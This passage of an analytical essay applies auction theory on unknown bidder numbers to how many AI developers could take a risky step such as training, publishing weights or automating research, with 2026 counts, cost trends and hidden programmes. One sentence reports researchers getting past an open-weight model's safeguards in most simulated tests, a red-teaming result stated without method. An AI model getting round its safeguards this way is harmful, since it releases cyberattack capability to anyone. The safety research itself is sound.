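In the first two rows, an outsider's average gives almost exactly the right answer for an insider. *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin, 2005) gives an example in which it is exactly right. A seller has k identical goods and is equally likely to face 4k or 8k bidders. A bidder whose estimate is x would bid x − 1/4 if it knew there were 4k bidders and x − 3/8 if it knew there were 8k. If it doesn't know which, it should bid x − 1/3, as if it were sure of the average, 6k. This bid gives a weight of one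 third to the smaller number and two thirds to the larger, because a bidder is twice as likely to find itself in an auction with twice as many bidders.

The bottom row of the table shows that nobody should rely on the shortcut when the possible counts are far apart. (The two entries in its last column are both solutions, for a reason that auctions make clearer.)

### When the adjustment does not apply

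A developer that would be capable in every scenario learns nothing about the count from its own capability. A company with the largest computing clusters and years of experience would be capable whether the count was five or twenty, so it should keep the outsider's even odds. If a developer would have been capable with probability 90% had there been five and 100% had there been twenty, its odds of five versus twenty become about 47:53, and s is 0.35. A start-up surprised to find it can match the leaders has much stronger reason to think that others can too.

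A developer must also avoid making the adjustment twice. If it based its odds on how easily it had reached the capability itself, those odds already include that evidence.

Developers with the same information about the industry can therefore be right to hold different beliefs about the count, and this changes what each should do. Suppose everyone knows that five leading developers are capable, and that fifteen newcomers are either all capable or all not. A newcomer that finds itself capable knows there are twenty capable developers, while the leaders don't know whether there are five or twenty. In one stable arrangement, the leaders use s = 0.43, as if there were only five actors, and the newcomers never take the step. If a newcomer gets a favourable result and supposes that all five leaders have held back, it should put the chance that the step is good at 43%, so it is right to hold back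 too. The leaders can ignore the newcomers because the newcomers never take the step.

That arrangement would suit the leaders, which is a reason to be careful with it. It depends on the newcomers sharing the leaders' goal, having no better evidence than the leaders have, and accepting that they should defer. If the newcomers act on every favourable result, the leaders' s of 0.43 does nothing to prevent the harm.

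If the count follows a Poisson distribution, a developer's own capability is no evidence about how many others are capable, because each organisation's capability is independent of the rest. Milchtaich shows that the Poisson case is the only one in which a participant's beliefs about the number of others match an outsider's beliefs about the total. This makes the Poisson assumption convenient for theorists, but it is risky for developers who all depend on the same chips and published research, because their capabilities may not be independent.

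### Auctions in which winning can be good news

Economists have studied auctions with an unknown number of bidders since at least the 1980s. *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) is an early example. Early work mostly concerned goods that each bidder values for its own separate reasons. If the bidders are also indifferent to risk, not knowing the number of rivals causes few complications in the standard auction formats. Each bidder bids a weighted average of what it would have bid for each possible number.

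The unilateralist's curse is closer to an auction of a good with a common value, such as a tract that holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it. Uncertainty about the number of bidders matters more in this kind of auction. Harstad and colleagues find that a bidder should still average over the possible numbers, but weight each by its probability when the bidder is on the boundary between winning and losing. This is the auction equivalent of supposing that one is decisive. The method can fail if the uncertainty is too wide. In one of their examples, there are either two bidders or some larger number, with equal probability. A stable way of bidding in which higher estimates always lead to higher bids exists only if the larger number is five or less.

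*Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) explains what goes wrong. In its auction, a good has either a high or a low value, each bidder has a private signal about the value, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution.

When the number of rivals is known, winning with a lower bid is worse news about the good's value, because it means that all the others were even more pessimistic. When the number is unknown, a low bid can also win because few others bid. A bidder with the lowest possible signal wins only if it has no rivals, so it learns nothing about the good's value from winning. A bidder with the highest possible signal also learns nothing, because it always expects to beat the others. Winning is the worst news for bidders with signals in between, so a plot of the good's expected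 value to the winner against the winner's signal is U-shaped, leaving aside what the signal itself reveals.

Bidders with fairly low signals do best by all making the same bid, because ties go to a random bidder, and a bidder is more likely to win a tie when it has few rivals. Winning with a bid just below the shared one is much better news, which Lauermann and Speit call the "winner's blessing". Bidders with still lower signals therefore compete to make the highest bid below the shared one. If bids can be any amount, no such highest bid exists, and the auction has no equilibrium when the expected number of bidders is large. If bids must be in whole cents, an equilibrium exists, with two groups of bidders one cent apart. In the numerical example, an equilibrium in which higher signals always lead to higher bids exists with five expected bidders but already disappears with nine.

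The lack of an equilibrium does not carry over to a choice between acting and not acting, because no one can bid just below someone else. The two-signal model always has at least one stable rule. The total in the condition is above zero when s is 0 and changes smoothly as s rises. If it reaches zero, the rule at that value of s is stable. If it stays positive up to s = 1, acting on every favourable result is stable.

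The U-shape carries over. In the bottom row of the table, an outsider gives even odds to five and eighty actors, which become about 6:94 for an insider. If the others never act, their restraint is not evidence of anything, and a developer with a favourable result should put the chance that the step is good at 75%. If each of the others acts on 7% of its favourable results, the chance falls to 39%, because there are probably many of them and their restraint is evidence of harm. But if they act on 25% of their favourable results, the chance rises to 60%. With eighty actors that willing, at least one would almost certainly have gone ahead, so their restraint suggests that there are only five.

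As a result, developers can settle on either of two rules. If everyone uses s = 0.03, no developer gains by changing its rule, and the same is true at s = 0.43. A third balance point, at 0.13, is unstable because a small rise in the others' willingness would make each developer want to be more willing still. The average error, weighted by the outsider's odds, is about 0.39 under both rules, but the rate of wrongful action is 26% under the cautious rule and 72% under the bold one. If a wrongful training run could be much worse than a delay, this difference matters far more than estimating the count more precisely. Careful reasoning by each developer on its own would not be enough to bring about the cautious rule.

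This requires wide uncertainty about the count. Lauermann and Speit note that in large auctions, a Poisson-distributed number of bidders stays close to its average, so the troublesome part of the curve affects bidders who rarely win. If the number is instead equally likely to be n or n², the problem extends to winning bids. With 10 or 100 bidders, for example, a bidder at the curve's lowest point near the top wins 44% of the time.

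Test results also vary in strength, which the two-signal model leaves out. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) points out that when a jury must be unanimous to convict, the verdict depends entirely on the signals at one extreme. Similarly, when any developer can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the most favourable results. A developer that gets an unusually good result without knowing how many developers there are cannot tell whether the result is remarkable or just what the luckiest of many would get.

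### When the count depends on whether the step is good

All of this assumes that the number of capable actors is the same whether the step is harmful or good. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, drop the equivalent assumption for auctions. One of their examples is a borrower that knows its own financial position and chooses how many banks to ask for a loan. If weak borrowers ask more banks, a bank should treat a request as slight evidence that the borrower is weak. Lauermann and Wolinsky call this a "participation curse".

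Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a training method's low cost makes many developers capable and also makes the step more dangerous, because anyone can copy the result. There are twenty capable developers if the step is harmful and five if it is good, drawn at random from the same pool. Before any tests, an outsider thinks the two cases are equally likely. A developer is four times as likely to be capable in the harmful case, so one that finds itself capable puts the odds that the step is good at 1 to 4. A favourable test result triples those odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. Even without considering what the others' restraint would mean, the developer should hold back, and so should everyone else, which means the group misses the step even when it is good.

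If there are instead twenty capable actors when the step is good and five when it is harmful, the group does much better. The right s is about 0.17, and the group takes 20% of harmful steps and misses only 6% of good ones. An actor's own capability is now evidence that the step is good, and more actors have a chance to take it when it would help.

Lauermann and Wolinsky find a similar threshold in auctions with many bidders. They multiply the strength of the best possible signal by the ratio of bidders in the high-value case to bidders in the low-value case. If the product is above 1, the price gives some information about the good's value, but if it is below 1, the winning bid is almost always the same whatever the good is worth. In the example of the cheap method, the equivalent product is 3 × 5/20, or 0.75, and the developers' behaviour also gives no information because nobody ever acts.

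It is unclear which case fits advanced AI. Cheap methods may let more developers build dangerous systems, but a method that many developers understand may also have been tested more. A developer that doesn't know whether widely reachable capabilities are more or less dangerous should at least consider that its own success in reaching one may be evidence about the danger.

### What it means that nobody has acted

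A developer may notice that a step has been possible for some time and that nobody has taken it. If hardly anyone else can take it, the lack of action is weak evidence against the step, and the developer can mostly trust its own tests. But if many others could have acted, looked at the evidence and decided against it, the developer should distrust a favourable result from those tests.

Lauermann and Speit design an auction in which the price first falls and then rises, and any bidder can stop the auction at any time and buy at the current price. A bidder who has waited a long time without anyone stopping the auction draws the more encouraging conclusion, that they are probably alone rather than facing many pessimistic rivals, and so is willing to pay more later on. In their example, this raises the seller's average revenue slightly, from 0.433 in an ordinary auction with a modest reserve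 price to 0.439.

A developer can draw the same conclusion only if it has reason to think it might be alone. Suppose it gives even odds to being the only capable actor or one of twenty, and the others would act on every favourable result. If nobody has acted, the odds that it is alone rise to more than 900 to 1, and a favourable result makes the step about 75% likely to be good, so it should act. If it is instead certain that there are twenty, the same evidence makes the step almost certainly harmful, so it should hold back.

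The inference is also weaker when the other developers are more cautious, because the fact that nothing has happened is then weaker evidence of how many there are. If they would act on only 11% of their favourable results, the chance of being alone rises only from 50% to 77%.

The history of the hydrogen bomb shows how hard it can be for an outsider to estimate how many groups could make a discovery. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. Someone who knew only that the secret had held could not have told whether few people could work it out or many could and chose to keep quiet. The magazine's success was some evidence that more than four groups could have done it.

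A third possible explanation is that everyone is waiting for someone else. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study investors who can each act now or wait to see what the others do. Having an opportunity to invest is a sign that conditions are good, and so is seeing others invest, but nobody learns anything if everyone waits (Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper). When investors can react to one another very quickly, investment can collapse. Once there are enough investors, adding more increases the number who delay without speeding up investment, so an observer could not work out how many there were from how fast they were acting. Groups can also be slow even when they know enough between them to decide well. Murto and Välimäki (2011), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*,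 find that in such games the best outcome in which everyone follows the same strategy still involves too much delay.

Each of those investors makes a profit that depends only on its own decision, so it can wait for others to go first and then copy them. Developers can't do this under the unilateralist's curse, because the first one to act settles the matter for everyone. Waiting is still useful, though, if it gives others time to publish their evidence.

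Someone who wants to be first may take a history of failure as a sign that fewer competitors remain. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) give the example of Didier Queloz, who began his doctorate in 1992. A decade of searching for planets around other stars had found none, which lowered the hope of success but also discouraged many competitors. Queloz joined the search and made a historic discovery. But a failed search would mostly have wasted his own time, whereas if a developer wrongly concludes that it has no competitors, everyone bears the consequences.

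A developer that already applies the correction should not become more cautious just because nobody has acted, since the correction already assumes that everyone else will hold back. It should become more cautious only if it gets new evidence, such as a sign that there are more capable actors than it had thought or that a particular rival finished its tests and declined. An announced delay, like Anthropic's, can provide both kinds of evidence, because it identifies a capable developer and gives its reasons. If a secret project reaches the same capability and quietly stops, other developers will undercount the capable actors and won't see the evidence that led the project to stop.

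## How many developers could take the step, as far as anyone can see?

In the examples so far, the step was a training run above a given level of capability. If the step is instead publishing a model's weights, a different set of organisations could act in the developer's place. The visible number of such organisations ranges from a handful to more than anyone could list, depending on the step.

The most expensive step is training a new frontier model, one more capable than any before it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The figures are a year old, and some are rough.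 Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. Chips alone also do not put a developer in the lead. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late November 2026 had similar top scores on most of the tests OpenAI chose to publish. A strict count of developers at the very front might therefore be two.

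More developers could match today's frontier some months from now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best model with downloadable weights on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An Anthropic model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, puts the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. According to scores Epoch AI published in May, the best recent models from Alibaba and DeepSeek came out roughly five to eight months after closed models of similar ability. These five developers and the five leaders make ten. ByteDance, Huawei, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia have all trained large models or own the chips to do so, and including them would bring the total to fifteen.

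Building on released weights doesn't require a large training run. Anyone who can rent a suitable server can download Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, train it further for a new purpose and remove its safeguards. Nobody counts how many people could do this.

Only developers that hold a model's weights can publish them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, so publishing an equally capable model would change little, and the remaining decision is whether to publish a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta above Kimi in a recent ranking. SpaceXAI probably belongs above Kimi too.

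A laboratory might also hand most of its AI research to AI systems. It would need a leading model and many chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and that in 2024 experiments used more computing power than final training runs did. The same five developers are the obvious candidates. Thezvi thinks the field is getting close to automating AI research, but no public test shows which of the five could do it.

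| Step | Visible count, late 2026 | Who | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new frontier model | about 5 (2 to 7) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Chip estimates for December 2025; test scores from November 2026 |
| Match today's frontier within about nine months | about 10 (7 to 15) | Those five, Moonshot, Amazon, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Lags on benchmarks, December 2025 to December 2026 |
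| Build on released weights | thousands, at a guess | Anyone who can rent a suitable server | Weights that Moonshot and Amazon published in November and December 2026 |
| Publish better weights than those already public | 4 or 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, probably SpaceXAI | Rankings from late 2026 |
| Automate AI research | 0 to 5 | The same five as for a new frontier model | Inferred from models and chips |

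The counts and ranges are judgments based on this evidence, not published estimates. They also leave out unreleased models and secret programmes.

### Is a laboratory one decision-maker?

A capable actor is one that could take the step without anyone else's consent, and some laboratories may not qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

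If a cloud company examined each training run and could refuse it, the laboratory and the cloud company would together count as one cautious capable actor. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, requiring a second actor's agreement would cut the rate of wrongly acting from 15.9% to 2.5%, but the two would miss 29.2% of good steps. There is little sign that cloud companies review runs this way. A company that has already sold the capacity has no obvious reason to judge each run by its effect on the public.

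A supplier can also be a separate capable actor. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google and also trains its own models, so if Anthropic holds back, SpaceX can still go ahead. But Google DeepMind and Google count as one actor, because the parent company controls both the chips and the laboratory.

Governments can reduce the number of actors able to take the step. The American Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly postponed its releases as a result. A Chinese laboratory that depends on such chips in effect needs the American government's consent for its next large training run. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips, which would remove its need for that consent. A government that can order a training run, or pay for its own, is an additional actor.

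A supplier or a government would have little chance to stop someone from publishing weights, because copying a file takes far less time than a training run. An employee with access to the weights or a thief could publish them. For this step, the 4 or 5 in the table is the number of organisations that hold the weights, and more people than that could release them.

### What the inventories count

No inventory lists capable developers directly. The most careful inventories list models and sort them by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

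Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Researchers reviewed releases from companies known to have enough chips, then searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and popular downloads for other models that scored as well as those already listed. They could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

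Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated a language model's training compute from its test scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, one of Alibaba's models used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI describes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

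Twelve developers made the 33 models, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made 19. Counting each model as a separate developer would give nearly three times the actual number.

The list also leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek, because their models used less compute than the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4 but scored 148 on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, compared with GPT-4's 126. A compute threshold made sense as a rough measure of capability when GPT-4 was new, but it now misses some of the developers closest to the frontier.

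The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and it requires the European Commission to publish a list of them. The list is the closest thing to an official register, but it covers models on the European market, so a developer could train a model, use it only internally and stay off the list.

Forecasts of model counts have the same limits. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. It describes its median projections as probably too low, because its database of notable models leaves many others out. At the same ratio of models to developers as in the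 list of 33, 30 models would mean about 11 developers, and the range of 10 to 80 would mean 4 to 29. Even these estimates may be too high, because a running total of models rises whenever the same few companies release another one.

Epoch AI's projection also counts the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which is closer to the number a developer needs. The historical median is three. In the central scenario, the count grows 11% a year to eleven in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. The table's upper figure for new frontier models comes from this projection. But the trend is weak, and the projections for 2030 range from 3 to 56.

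Chips are easier to track than training runs because a few manufacturers sell most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But counting owners would miss some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides the big American cloud companies and Chinese customers, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers only one frontier developer, xAI. A significant minority of the chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI can only label "Other".

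Developers can also rent plenty of computing capacity. Epoch AI has pointed out that the leading laboratories probably do not use most of the world's AI chips. A million H100s could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so one run needs at most about forty thousand. A newcomer with enough money could rent that many without appearing in any table of chip owners.

### How falling costs add developers

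Training a model to a fixed level of performance costs less every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more organisations can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

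The access effect gives a simple formula for when a smaller developer can join. Suppose a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/g^t. A developer whose budget is smaller than C by a factor of R can afford it once g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln g

| Budget smaller by a factor of | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
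| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The formula assumes a fixed budget. If the smaller developer's budget also doubles each year, g effectively doubles. At g = 3, a developer with a hundredth of the money can then take the step in 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

The number of developers this adds depends on how many organisations have each budget, which nobody knows. Suppose for illustration that ten times as many organisations can afford a tenth of the price. The number of capable developers would then grow by a factor of g each year, so five would become fifty after 2.1 years at g = 3, and after less than seven months at g = 60. A developer using a year-old count would therefore underestimate the number by at least a factor of three.

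Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are difficult to engineer as well as expensive. The formula therefore gives the earliest date at which a developer could afford the capability, and the developer may well need longer to achieve it.

The value of g is disputed. Some examples that Pilz and colleagues cite imply that it is between 3 and 4. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year.

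For language models, the usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI has since arrived at about 6, using its index of benchmark scores. Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could control AI development, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16 or 60, depending on how he combined the results. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. (All three estimates are for compute. Cheaper chips would add a factor of about 1.4 a year.)

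These estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text after pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also reflect the later stages of training, which have improved a great deal. Scher measured catch-up by finding, for each level of capability, the model that had reached it with the least compute so far. The first developer to reach a level is usually trying to get there soon rather than to minimize compute, so the next ones can often use much less right away.

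Two comparisons from Epoch AI's data show how much this matters. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher and used about a sixth of the compute, which implies that g was at least 2.8. But a DeepSeek model released in May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with about an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of about 4,000 a year. That rate isn't credible as a trend. If the estimates for both models are right, it mostly reflects how much more compute Anthropic had used than it needed.

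A developer counting its rivals wants to know how soon others could do what it has just done, so the catch-up rate is still the more relevant one. An estimate of 3 is probably too low for that purpose, and the estimate of 60 rests on too little evidence to plan around.

### How long the lead lasts

The lag of open-weight models is a more direct measure. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. For January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

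Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. And closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

Raschka's figure of 93 days for December 2026 is in line with this, but it depends on the day the lag is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Tom's Hardware wrote at about the same time that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That was partly a prediction of the effects of new restrictions, and it used a different index, on which Anthropic's best model scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

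The lag for a particular dangerous capability may differ from the average. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, on cyber tasks. The model was four months behind the frontier on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind.

Anthropic's restraint shows what such a lag means in practice. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities, and anyone could download its weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor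 of Z.ai, and have an interest in presenting open weights as dangerous. Defenders used the five months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so the restriction did achieve something.

So one developer's restraint gained time, and a developer deciding whether to hold back should ask how much time it can expect to gain. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that society's protection depends on how long a harmful capability takes to spread after a large developer discovers it.

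### What distillation explains

A short lag is surprising if the followers spend much less. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training runs triples each year. If leaders and followers both match that trend and g is also 3, the leaders' effective resources grow ninefold a year, and a follower that lags by four months has about half the leader's budget (the cube root of 9 is about 2.1). Even at g = 60, it would have more than a sixth. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute of GPT-5, a somewhat more capable model that OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the mismatch is large enough to need an explanation.

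One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Developers often use this standard technique to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese laboratories are widely believed to owe much of their progress to distilling American models without permission, but several of them deny this. Followers could also be more efficient, or have tuned their models to the benchmarks. We cannot tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

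New evidence on the importance of distillation may come soon. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy. These measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek. If distillation was important, the lag should now grow. But the United States tightened its rules on chip rentals at about the same time, so a longer lag could have either cause.

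A developer that depends on distillation does not add to the count, because it cannot train a new frontier model until someone else has built one. It may not need a public release, though, if it can get access to a restricted model. A leader that decides to train therefore also enables some other developers to catch up a few months later. If it counts every follower as an independent rival, it will underestimate what its own restraint can achieve. But followers that are catching up through better methods of their own might get there without the leaders, only later.

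### Why the newest step stays expensive

Developing more advanced AI is getting more expensive, even as existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the cost of hardware for the largest training run roughly triples each year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

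A developer with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind the leaders even as its models improve. If the leaders triple their spending each year, it loses another six months every year when g is 3, and two and a half months when g is 60. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The leaders also keep some of their improved methods secret, which widens the gap.

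The leaders' advantage can shrink if extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which software did with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. After that, the leaders had little room to improve, and everyone else could catch up. The same might happen with a dangerous capability. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a disaster, being well beyond that level does not help much unless the leaders can use their better models for defence.

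A developer considering a step at the frontier can thus start from a count of about five, which may stay small for years. If it is worried about a fixed level of capability, the count also starts at about five, but it will grow. During Anthropic's six-week delay, the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall by about 12% at g = 3 and 38% at g = 60. Neither drop would be enough for a developer with a tenth of the budget to afford it. A two-year delay would be enough at g = 6 or more. If the leaders all stopped, though, costs would probably fall more slowly, since some of the improvement comes from their own research.

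## How many capable actors could be hidden?

The counts in the last section cover only developers that outsiders can see. Secrecy can hide others. Outsiders may not know that an organisation exists or that it works on AI. They may know the organisation well but underestimate what it can do, or know what it can do but not what it plans.

The true count of capable actors can be higher than the visible one if some organisations are unknown or underestimated. Secret plans do not change the true count, because it includes every organisation that could act, whatever it intends. For a new frontier model, Meta belongs in the count because it could train one, even if it doesn't plan to do so soon. Its plans affect how likely it is to train one, which a developer has to estimate separately.

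### Models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies often have better models than the public can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, expects the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that develop them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticises safety policies that focus on testing a model just before release, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it.

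In two cases from 2026, outsiders learned about such models because the company chose to reveal something. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected defenders, and in October OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts that came from a model it had not released. If either company had kept quiet, its rivals would probably have found out later, perhaps only when another company did the same thing.

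Neither model added to the number of developers at the frontier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already counted. But when a developer is deciding whether to train a system above a given capability, another may already have trained one in secret. The developer could then spend months deciding whether to be first, even though its choice no longer determines whether such a system gets built. It can easily check whether anyone has released such a system, but not whether anyone has trained one.

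Concealment can also lead observers to overcount capable developers. If one company has privately moved far ahead, fewer organisations can take the next step than public rankings suggest.

Outsiders know least about well-funded laboratories that publish little. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. That is about 6% of what OpenAI committed to computing in 2026 alone, and probably too little for a new frontier model, but it might be enough to match today's frontier some months later. Chinese laboratories are also hard to assess. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the source of the chip estimates for the five leading developers, does not cover them yet. Even its American figures rely heavily on spending and power use, because developers rarely disclose their chips.

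### Secret state programmes

China recently hid a large technical project to develop chipmaking machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype, kept in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, that produces the extreme ultraviolet light manufacturers need to etch the circuits of the most advanced chips. Until then, only the Dutch company ASML had mastered the technology.

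Former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. Recruits worked under false names and carried identity cards to match. Huawei, which helps coordinate thousands of engineers in the wider effort, kept its teams apart so none knew what the others were working on. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

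He may still prove partly right. When Reuters published its report in December, the machine had not produced a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to match the West.

China's ambition to make its own advanced chips was well known, but its progress was secret. Some evidence was public all along. A team under ASML's former head of light source technology had filed eight patents in 18 months, and a state institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Several people talked to reporters less than a year after the prototype was finished. Such cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because they exclude projects that nobody has exposed.

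The idea that China is secretly training a frontier model remains a conjecture, and the chip project is not evidence for it. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military complex could house the data centres for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its author found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but describes the review as preliminary and non-specialist, and adds that a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence.

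A well-hidden project would leave no visible signs, but the absence of signs does not make it more likely that one exists. Suppose a real project would have been detected by now with probability d. If nothing has been detected, the odds that the project exists should be multiplied by 1 − d. This barely changes the odds if d is small and lowers them a lot if d is large.

The United States runs classified AI programmes. *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, an older press report republished by DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, describes secret research on using AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers. Such a system has a narrow purpose and does not require a frontier training run.

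As far as the public record shows, an American "Manhattan Project for AGI" is only a proposal. A commission that advises Congress recommended one in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which was based on a year of research into how such a project might work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and executives at leading laboratories, described it as something the government would still have to set up. This is weak evidence that no such project existed then, because anyone who knew of one would have had to keep quiet.

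Hardware is a better reason to doubt that many capable developers are hidden. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies own most AI supercomputers and that their machines have outpaced those of governments and universities. A secret American project at the frontier would therefore probably need the chips, and perhaps the staff, of a company already counted. It might add the government as a decision-maker, but probably not an entirely unknown developer. Less is publicly known about other states, but their main constraint is also how many chips they could obtain.

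### What a frontier-scale project would give away

SpaceXAI had the smallest chip fleet of the five leading developers in December 2025, and it had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s. A hidden rival of that size would have to buy or rent its chips, house, power and cool them, and find people to run them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors could find chips that a country failed to declare under an international agreement. It starts from Epoch AI's estimates, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could also trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest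 hidden cluster.

A million is enough for one project of SpaceXAI's size, but only if a single owner has collected most of it. (The estimate does not include chips smuggled into China, which could have come out of the other categories.)

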